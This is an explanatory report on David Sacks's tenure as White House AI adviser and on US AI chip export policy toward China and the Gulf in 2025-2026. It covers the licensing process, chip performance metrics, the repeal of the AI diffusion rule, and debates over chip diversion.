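# David Sacks and US policy on AI chip exports to China, 2025

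## The adviser's post, the licensing system and the chips

David Sacks is a South African-born American venture capitalist who served as President Donald Trump's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto from January 2025 to March 2026. The press called him the AI czar. One of the most disputed parts of his tenure concerned AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to sell the most powerful of them to China.

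Sacks argued that the United States would win the AI race by selling its chips widely, so that other countries built on American technology. Officials and legislators known as China hawks opposed him because they thought it more important to deny China computing power than to sell to it. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), the hawks mostly prevailed after 2022, and both parties in Congress welcomed the controls on chip exports. During Sacks's tenure, the government dropped a worldwide chip-licensing rule left by the Biden administration, agreed to large chip sales to the Gulf states and allowed sales to China to resume.

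### The post

Trump announced Sacks's appointment to the new post of White House AI and crypto czar on December 5, 2024, on his own social network. Sacks, then 52, had been chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal and had founded Yammer, a workplace messaging company that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion. He started his investment firm, Craft Ventures, in 2017. He was also a prominent fundraiser for Trump and close to the incoming vice president, JD Vance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024).

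Sacks joined as a special government employee, a part-time status that lets people keep outside work and serve up to 130 days a year, with or without pay. He stayed at Craft. He had said on his podcast that a clause in the firm's fund agreements would probably prevent him from taking a full-time government job. Bloomberg Government noted that the status did not require him to sell his investments or disclose them publicly. Conflict-of-interest rules still applied, so he had to stay out of matters that could affect his holdings unless he obtained a waiver, which he later did.

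The post needed no Senate confirmation, so no committee questioned Sacks before he took it up. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he left in March 2026 after indicating in a television interview that he had reached his 130-day limit. Mitchell adds that the days were not consecutive. If they covered his whole tenure, as his explanation implies, he was on duty for about three calendar days in ten.

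Nothing in the job let him issue a licence or refuse one.

### Who decides on a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president the power to control exports of sensitive goods, and the Secretary of Commerce runs the system on the president's behalf, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy (U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, 2021). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export regulations day to day and chairs the process through which the other departments take part, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

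BIS has several ways to change what a company may sell. It can rewrite the regulations, often with immediate or near-immediate effect, because the Act does not require it to publish a proposal first. It can notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. Or it can leave the rules alone and decide individual applications. The Act also forbids any fee for considering an application, which became a problem in August 2025, when the government asked Nvidia for a share of its China revenue.

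The Act's statement of policy supports both sides of the argument about chips. It lists preserving American military superiority among the purposes of export controls. It also ties national security to American companies' competitiveness in world markets, and states that controls imposed by one country alone are less effective when buyers can get the goods elsewhere. Sacks's case for selling chips therefore rested on considerations that the Act recognizes.

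The BIS regulation *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets out the steps for handling a license application. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS decides it, returns it or refers it to the other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application they choose. They then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that recommends denial must give its legal grounds. If a department sends no recommendation in that time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

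If the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder:

- The Operating Committee takes it first. Its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, hears the departments and decides alone.
- A department that disagrees has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials of assistant-secretary rank decide by majority vote.
- The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the cabinet secretaries themselves, and must come from the head of the objecting department.
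- A department that loses there may appeal to the president.

The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time spent on such things as checks on the buyer or negotiations over conditions. An agency that objects has to escalate the dispute itself. If Commerce favours a sale and Defense does not, Defense has to keep appealing, and by the third level the Secretary of Defense has to sign the letter personally.

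President Clinton set up this ladder by executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). The order names the members of each committee, including non-voting places for the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies, but gives no seat to a White House adviser. Sacks could affect a licence only by persuading the Secretary of Commerce, another cabinet member with a say in it, or Trump. This limit is weaker in practice than on paper, because the president is at the top of the ladder and can also have the rules changed.

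### The National Security Council in 2025

The larger questions, such as which chips should need a licence for export to China, would ordinarily pass through the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates the departments on security policy. According to *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026), committees under the Council's senior directors are meant to draw up options, deputies from the departments test them, cabinet members debate the remaining ones, and the president decides knowing the objections. The article is a critic's account. Curlee was the Council's acting senior director for intelligence programmes at the end of the Biden administration and in the first days of Trump's second, and the White House removed Curlee from the Council on April 2, 2025.

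According to Curlee, the process was failing before the spring. In the administration's first weeks, the senior directors for China, Russia and the Middle East tried to restart meetings between departments, but the White House chief of staff had the meetings suspended.

On April 2 Trump met Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, who gave him a list of Council staff she considered disloyal. The next day Reuters reported that the White House had fired or reassigned at least six Council officials, in a story KSL published as *White House national security officials fired, sources say, in Trump's first purge*. One was David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security, whose portfolio was the closest to chips. The Hudson Institute, a think tank he later joined, lists export controls among his specialities in its profile, *David Feith*. At least 20 staff had been dismissed by late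 April, according to *US National Security Council thinned by recent firings, sources say* (Slattery, 2025).

The national security adviser, Mike Waltz, left his post on May 1. Curlee writes that his deputy, Alex Wong, also left, but three weeks later the Taipei Times (2025), which described Wong as hawkish on China, still called his position unclear. Secretary of State Marco Rubio took over Waltz's job while keeping his own. On May 23, the White House dismissed dozens more people. The Taipei Times, citing the Financial Times, reported that Ivan Kanapathy, the senior director for Asia, kept his post but lost his entire staff, including the China team.

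All the reported counts show a deep cut to the Council's staff, but they differ on its size. Slattery and Holland (2025), in *White House National Security Council slashes staff in dramatic restructuring, sources say*, report more than 300 people under Biden, well under half that number before the May cuts, and a planned total of about 50 afterward. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported a reduction of about half from a then-current 350. Some of the difference is probably due to who is counted as staff. Curlee counts only policy staff and gives 186 at the end of Biden's term and fewer than 50 by June 2025.

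An analysis on Magzter from April 2025 interpreted Feith's removal as a sign that the China hawks were losing the battle for influence, but the reporting on motive is less clear. Sources gave Reuters several explanations, none of which concerned chips, including problems with background checks, suspected leaks and views that Trump's allies found too interventionist. Trump denied that Loomer had anything to do with the dismissals, and two sources said that some of them came before she met him.

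The effect on chip policy is also unclear. With Feith and the China team gone, fewer people in the White House had the job of advising the president against a sale, which may have given an adviser like Sacks more influence. But Slattery and Holland's sources expected authority to move from the Council to the State and Defense Departments, which both vote on licences, and Rubio had been a China hawk throughout his years in the Senate. Curlee's examples of what went wrong are tariffs, Venezuela and Iran, so the link to chips is an inference.

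The hawks suffered another loss at the Commerce Department in October 2025, when Trump withdrew his nomination of Landon Heid, a China hawk, as assistant secretary for export administration, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. The assistant secretary chairs the second stage of the appeals process.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The rules that Sacks inherited date from October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chip-making equipment to China. BIS justified the rules on military grounds, saying that advanced chips train AI models that can improve the design of weapons and surveillance systems. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a BIS revision issued that October, changed how the rules measure a chip and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other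 countries, partly to stop diversion, the movement of chips from an approved buyer to a barred one. For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, it set a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. For most of the newly covered countries, it set a presumption of approval. Companies headquartered in China now needed a licence to install these chips anywhere in the world, because they could otherwise train their models in data centres in third countries.

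The main objection Sacks would later raise had already appeared in the public comments on the 2022 rule, where a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that broad controls would leave a vacuum for foreign products, including Chinese ones, to fill. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls imposed by only one country and intended to keep its own as narrow as possible.

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both high computing power and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia kept the computing power, slowed the connection, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In response, BIS stopped using connection speed as a test in 2023, as the National Law Review explained, and based the rule on computing power.

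### How the rules measure a chip

The measure is total processing performance, or TPP. It takes the number of operations a chip can do each second at its peak, in trillions, and multiplies that by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying speed by bit length gives the same TPP in both cases, so a seller can't make a chip look weaker by quoting its speed at a different precision.

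From Nvidia's published figures, the H100 and the H20, the chip it designed for China after the 2023 revision, come out as follows:

H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

(Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 also prints a figure twice as high, 3,958 trillion. It assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, and the export rules do not count that shortcut.)

Exporting a data-centre chip to China requires a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold, and the H20's is about half of it.

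BIS also looks at performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this second test, a buyer could get around the main limit with many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800. A chip below that limit still needs a licence if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists the second pair of numbers. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. Its TPP is 2,368 because Nvidia designed it to fit just inside both limits. Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence until the government's letter of April 2025.

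### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance. It leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can fetch the numbers it works on from memory. The H20 has higher memory bandwidth than the H100.

| | H20 | H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 terabytes per second | 3.35 terabytes per second |

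This matters because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory. The chip then performs only about one multiplication and one addition with each weight.

A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Reading the weights once, as a chip must do for each token, takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21. The arithmetic for one token takes the H20 about half a millisecond and the H100 less than a tenth of one. Because both chips spend nearly all their time reading from memory, the H20 generates text slightly faster, even though it has only about 15 percent of the H100's computing power.

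The H20's advantage shrinks as more people use the model at once. A chip can read the weights once for a whole batch of requests, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows with the batch. In this simplified example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at around 45 simultaneous requests. Real systems also have to read stored data on each conversation from memory, which favours the H20 because it has more bandwidth. Processing a user's prompt, as opposed to writing the reply, favours the H100, because a chip can handle all the words of the prompt together.

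In training, as with a very large batch, the chips process huge numbers of tokens in parallel. They use each weight many times per fetch, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The H100's lead of nearly seven to one in TPP therefore translates almost fully into faster training, and a company training a large model on H20s would need several times as many chips, along with the extra power and networking to run them.

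So TPP is a reasonable guide to how well a chip handles conventional training, but a poor guide to how well it runs a finished model. Training and running models also overlap more than they did when BIS wrote the 2022 rule. Developers now train reasoning models partly by having them generate many attempted solutions and rewarding the good ones, and the H20 is good at the kind of work needed to generate those attempts.

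## The AI diffusion rule and what replaced it, January to July 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration began using TPP to ration chips by country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, took effect on January 13, 2025. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, so the Trump administration had about four months to decide whether to keep it.

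Until then, American companies could ship advanced chips to most of the world without a licence. The new rule required a licence for every country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was based, how many chips it wanted and what security measures it would accept. The worldwide requirement covered H100-class chips but not the H20, so the rule did not affect Nvidia's H20 sales to China.

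### Three groups of countries

The top group consisted of 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could receive any number of chips without a licence, but they had to certify once that they would not pass the chips to anyone outside the group, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a leading model. BIS chose the 18 because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

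The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The rule left their treatment unchanged, and BIS would still presume that export license applications should be denied.

Everyone else landed in the middle. That included NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, along with India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states, to which Trump would soon agree to sell chips on a large scale. BIS gave each of these countries the same cap, a combined TPP of 790 million for the years 2025 to 2027. It would presume approval of licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterward. In H100s, the cap comes to

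790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

or about 50,000 chips over three years. India had the same cap as Malta.

A middle country could get more than that, however, because BIS left other routes open.

| Route for buyers in a middle country | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
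| Ordinary licences, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A validated company was a data-centre owner that had passed a detailed review of its security and ties to China. BIS explained in the Q&A published with the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that these companies' chips did not count toward the country's cap. Several validated companies could operate in the same country. BIS set their limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

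Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could use a single authorization to build data centres anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries, as long as they kept at least 75 percent of their computing power inside the allied group and put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company could therefore have built a large data centre in India without counting against India's limit of 50,000 chips.

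Local buyers who wanted large numbers of chips without going through American vetting had the most reason to object. One example was a government hoping to own a national AI data centre on its own terms.

### The control on model weights

The rule also introduced the first American export controls on model weights. Anyone who steals a trained model's weights can use the model and remove the safeguards its developer added. BIS required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. By default, it would deny licences for destinations outside the allied group, but companies based inside the group could store their own models in most other countries if they met security conditions.

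BIS was strict because a single leak of model weights would be permanent. Unlike a diverted chip, stolen weights can be copied endlessly. The control exempted models whose weights anyone could already download. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best of those, since there would be little reason to steal them. It put no new limit on using an American model over the internet.

A country that put its whole cap of 50,000 H100s into one data centre could have trained a model large enough for BIS to control. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, which is a plausible rate for a training run, the chips would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS was counting on leading developers to move on to larger models in the meantime, because they were multiplying the scale of their training every year.

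### The case for the rule

Biden officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where the earlier controls required no licence. BIS cited reports that this had happened, and it had little chance to examine buyers in those countries before a sale. A worldwide licence requirement would let BIS record where large numbers of chips went and attach conditions, and the caps would limit how many could be diverted through any one country.

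The rule also aimed to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block. A company that trains its best model in a country with weak security risks having the model's weights stolen. BIS also said that a staged release would give the government time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the means to build it spread.

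Like Sacks, BIS saw benefits in selling chips abroad, but it disagreed with him over the terms. It wrote that foreign buyers would find uses for AI that American companies would miss, and that American developers might need large clusters overseas to stay ahead.

The small-order exception looks like a weak point. A smuggler with ten front companies might have collected 17,000 H100s a year without a licence, because each company could have claimed 1,700. BIS had tried to limit this by barring sales through distributors, requiring each buyer to certify its running total, and requiring the seller to notify BIS of any shipment of more than about 200 H100s. These checks would have left records, but they depended on buyers telling the truth.

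### Sacks's case against it

On May 9, 2025, Sacks wrote on X, "To win the AI race, the AI diffusion rule must go" (Klimasinska, 2025, *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says*, Bloomberg).

Sacks argued first that a cap would insult friendly governments by implying that Washington did not trust them with American technology. The rule's text partly supports him. It named the 18 favoured countries, so the governments of Poland and Portugal had to explain to their voters why they were not included. The ways around the cap also required either promises from a country's government or an American review of its companies.

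Sacks then argued that partners who could not get enough American equipment would buy from China instead. This step in his argument most needs evidence. A country with plans for 10,000 chips would never have reached its cap, so the cap alone gave it no reason to buy from Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's. The argument is stronger for the few countries that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips, especially the Gulf states. Even for those countries, it depends on Huawei having enough good chips to export.

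Programmers write software for the chips they have and engineers learn to maintain them, so after some years, switching to another maker means redoing much of that work. Sacks concluded that the country with the largest share of the world market would set the standard, and that sales lost early would be hard to win back. This is a reasonable account of how computing platforms take hold, but it applies to data centres that American cloud companies build and run abroad as well as to chips sold to local owners, and the diffusion rule had provided for such data centres.

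The market-share argument partly answers the Biden officials' point about location. If a country that cannot buy American chips builds a data centre with Chinese ones instead, the United States has no say in how it is used. Selling chips with conditions might give Washington more influence than refusing to sell them.

The market-share argument is much weaker against concerns about diversion. A chip that a middleman resells to a Chinese company counts toward Nvidia's market share like any other, but China still gets the computing power. Anyone who wanted to drop the caps therefore needed another way to track the chips.

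Like Sacks, American chip and data-centre companies, including Nvidia and Oracle, strongly objected to the rule, which would have limited their sales, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By July, Sacks was applying the same reasoning to China itself. Lowe (2025) reports in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* that he wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei while keeping their best chips out of China.

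### The withdrawal and the May guidance

On May 13, four days after Sacks's post and two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, without saying when. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that earlier controls stayed in place, including licence requirements for China, Russia and certain Middle Eastern countries. The Gulf states still needed licences but no longer faced a cap.

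BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day, one on the use of American chips to train AI models, one on preventing diversion, and one on advanced chips made in China (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025).

The guidance on Chinese chips drew on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to deal in an item knowing that someone has broken the export rules in making or moving it. Huawei's designs and the factories that make its chips rely on American technology, so if nobody had a licence for that use, a company anywhere that buys or runs the chips may also be breaking American law. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that, under the guidance, using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would be a violation. BIS had put out an updated press release by May 16, according to Akin. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's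 *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* gives a milder wording, that using the chips "risks violating" the controls, with penalties that could include prison. The milder wording allows a company to show that its chips were lawful.

This guidance is in tension with Sacks's argument. He had warned that partners would turn to Huawei if the United States capped their purchases. Four days later, the administration he served told those partners that turning to Huawei could break American law. If the threat deterred them, Huawei was a less realistic alternative than Sacks had suggested, and the caps would have done less harm. His warning still holds if they ignored the threat, but in that case the guidance achieved little.

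The administration's other two documents addressed diversion. According to Morrison Foerster, companies now had to treat certain requests for computing power as a red flag and either resolve the doubt or apply for a licence. BIS also warned of consequences for letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, read the guidance as focusing more narrowly on China's access.

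The change shifted the job of checking buyers from BIS to the sellers for exports to most countries. BIS would have reviewed large sales in advance under the diffusion rule and capped what it could not verify. Under the guidance, it could punish a seller for misjudging a buyer if it later found out. Honest buyers in friendly countries had far less paperwork, but BIS got no new record of where the chips had gone, and sellers had a reason not to look too closely at buyers who placed very profitable orders.

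### The Action Plan and the export order

Sacks's view became official policy on July 23, 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan and Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The order's goal was to have American AI technologies, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide". Under the plan, agencies were to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies (quoted in MeriTalk, *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*).

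A full-stack package combines American chips and data-centre equipment with American models and applications. The bundling matters to the argument about standards because a country that buys only Nvidia chips can still run Chinese models on them.

The plan also called for tighter enforcement of the existing chip controls. It asked agencies to explore building location checks into advanced chips, which could reveal that a chip sold to one country had been moved to another. These checks would address the gap in the market-share argument more directly than the May guidance did, because they would not depend on the seller's judgment. The July plan kept the Biden officials' concern about diversion but dropped their limits on quantity.

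The Commerce Department launched the export programme on October 21, meeting the order's 90-day deadline, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. But companies could not submit proposals until April 1, 2026, by which time Sacks had left. They had until June 30 to apply, and the department intended to decide on each proposal within 60 days of finding it complete (Federal Register, 2026).

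### Repeal in November 2026

The May announcement was a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation, so the diffusion rule formally remained in place for another 18 months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only begun to rescind the diffusion rule, and that how it used its enforcement staff in the meantime was an internal matter.

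GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated May 12, agreed that the rescission was unfinished. But it found that the refusal to enforce the rule was final and applied to every company, so Commerce should have submitted it to both houses of Congress, which could then have voted to overturn it. Commerce had weakened its case by telling GAO that its own decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

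The delay also created uncertainty about the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies operating abroad. The diffusion rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations, and after BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS answered on May 31, 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). For about a year, exporters therefore had some reason to doubt that the control on exports through foreign subsidiaries, a route that had worried the Biden officials, was still in force.

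BIS came close to issuing a replacement while Sacks was still in his post. It sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post on the official notice.

BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, eight months after Sacks left. The repealed parts included the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). BIS kept an exception for companies that make or develop chips, and it continued to apply American controls worldwide to advanced chips that foreign factories produce with American technology.

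The new rule has no worldwide licence requirement and no country caps, but it restores some of the controls that the Trump administration had set aside. BIS now requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. The diffusion rule would have capped chip exports to all five. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The new rule also restricts remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centre over the internet. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

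The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The council had lost most of its staff in the spring of 2025.

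## The Gulf compute agreements, May to November 2025

On May 13, 2025, the day the Commerce Department gave up the diffusion rule, Sacks was in Riyadh for the start of Trump's tour of the Gulf. He told a Saudi-American investment forum that the United States could manage the security risks of AI without blocking the spread of its chips, Reuters reported. He also said there was "not a risk" of the technology reaching the wrong hands through "a friend like Saudi Arabia", according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. By May 15, Trump had announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

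### The terms

The main Saudi buyer was Humain, a new AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its first order was for 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The chipmaker AMD also signed a $10 billion partnership in the kingdom, and Amazon's cloud business committed $5 billion, according to *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

The Emirati agreement was much larger. Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi covering 10 square miles and drawing 5 gigawatts of power, starting with 1 gigawatt. The builder is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. The computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, according to the US Department of Commerce's press release *UAE and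 US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would run the data centres.

Neither government said how many chips the campus would get. The usual figure came from Reuters' sources, and Arab Times gives it as up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips each year from 2025. In September, a New York Times investigation that later won a Pulitzer Prize (available in full in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*) reported that American negotiators had received an emailed proposal in early May that raised the number from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000. A fifth would go to G42 and most of the rest to American companies.

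The size of the campus is consistent with that rate. The National (2025) reported an estimate by Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, that the campus's 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, which equals five years of imports at 500,000 a year.

In return, the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States as large as those in Abu Dhabi, to bring their national security regulations closer to American ones, and to protect American technology against diversion. The two governments would work together to check customers' identities. They gave themselves 30 days to set up a working group to carry out the agreement, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. But they published few details, and Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether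 the agreements would restrict who could use the chips, or for what.

### How the number compares with the old cap

At 500,000 chips a year, the Emirates would receive 1.5 million between 2025 and 2027. Even if every chip were an H100, that would be 30 times the diffusion rule's ordinary cap of about 50,000 H100s. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy count one GB200, a more powerful Blackwell product, as about 2.5 H100s. If every chip were a GB200, the total would be 75 times the cap.

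These ratios exaggerate the change, because the cap did not cover American cloud companies or vetted foreign ones. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that many hundreds of thousands of chips could have reached the Gulf under the rule if those routes are included.

G42's fifth of the 1.5 million chips, or 300,000, is a fairer comparison because American companies would control most of the rest. If those were all H100s, they would fit just under the diffusion rule's 2027 limit of 320,000 for a single reviewed company, but 300,000 GB200s would equal 750,000 H100s, more than twice the limit. RUSI describes the chips as H100s, but the Times reported that many would be among the most advanced on the market. G42 would also have had to pass a review of its ties to China to qualify for that limit.

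Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk. They set the threshold for danger at roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years for Gulf-owned companies, which would put those companies on course for data centres as large as those leading developers use. G42's reported share would amount to 500,000 H100-equivalents over two years.

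### Sacks in the negotiation

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, names Sacks and Sriram Krishnan as the leaders of the American negotiating team. The Times interviewed more than 75 people, many of them anonymously. It reports that Sacks argued in meetings from late April that chip sales to the Middle East should be effectively unlimited, given suitable safeguards. Emirati diplomats attended one of those meetings. The White House said that Sacks did not join the negotiations until May.

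Sacks also made a financial case for the agreements. On a podcast in May he asked whether the Gulf states should be "the piggy bank for American A.I. or for Chinese A.I." According to ChinaTalk, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that defended the agreements, similarly argued that the Gulf had money and electricity and the American build-out needed both. ChinaTalk doubted the need for Gulf money, because the big American technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year and could borrow cheaply. More money might add little if the real limit was the supply of chips. ChinaTalk found the argument about electricity stronger.

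According to the Times, several senior officials tried to block the May proposal or toughen it. They wanted the Emirates to guarantee in advance that it would cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks replied that more demands could prevent a deal and that later talks could settle the security guarantees. Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, wanted an agreement before the president's trip. Other negotiators complained that Sacks's open support for the sale had already reduced their leverage. They still had some, because G42 needed licences from BIS before it could receive the chips.

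The Times also reported that David Feith, whom Trump dismissed from the National Security Council in April, had been promoting a plan to restrict foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. Laura Loomer, the activist who had met Trump shortly before the dismissal, said her objection to Feith had nothing to do with the chip talks. Whatever the motive, his dismissal removed a known opponent of the Emirati request about a month before the agreement.

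Some of Sacks's colleagues worried about his business ties. Early investors in his firm, Craft Ventures, included the Saudi sovereign wealth fund and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which Sheikh Tahnoon now oversees. Craft said the Emirati money was a tiny percentage of its funds. On March 31, the White House counsel gave Sacks a waiver to work on decisions that might affect his holdings, on the grounds that AI investments made up less than 2 percent of his own assets and less than 1 percent of Craft's, and that he and the firm were selling nearly all of them. The White House said Sacks had no financial interest in the chip deal, and the Times did not report that he made money from it.

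### Could China get the chips?

Administration officials were trying to slow the deals down while Trump was still in the Gulf, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. On May 19, eight Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to Lutnick and Rubio asking them to reconsider. Senate Democrats (2025) pointed out that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had worked with Huawei and held joint exercises with the Chinese military, and warned that China's armed forces could use Gulf data centres to train models. They also objected that American start-ups were already waiting for chips that would now go abroad.

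Sacks thought diversion was an easy problem to solve. In May he said that AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an auditor could visit the data centre and "count server racks". He repeated the point at an Amazon conference in June (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). In July he called stories of chip smuggling overblown and said he knew that the Gulf states would honour their security agreement (The National, 2025).

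Sacks's answer works best against smuggling from a known data centre. Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so 100,000 chips, G42's reported yearly share, would fill about 1,400 racks. An inspector can count that many and would easily notice a missing rack, but a missing chip would be harder to spot. ChinaTalk objected that chips can be slid out of a rack in minutes and that an auditor counting racks would not notice a dummy in place of a real chip. Inspectors would have to open the racks and check serial numbers, or verify the chips' identities cryptographically.

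There would also have to be enough inspectors. ChinaTalk cited a 2022 interview in which Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, said the Commerce Department had two people in China to carry out site visits. BIS does have at least one export control officer in the Emirates.

In March 2026, the Justice Department indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people, alleging that their scheme had sent "massive quantities of servers" to China, The National (2026) reported. If the charges are true, bulk alone does not prevent large-scale smuggling. But the charges do not show that anyone could have taken servers from a data centre under regular inspection, which is the situation Sacks was describing.

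An auditor counting server racks would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Abu Dhabi to train a model, because the chips never move. Detecting this would require records of who is using the machines and for what. ChinaTalk considered remote access far more likely than physical smuggling and noted that Sacks's statement did not address it.

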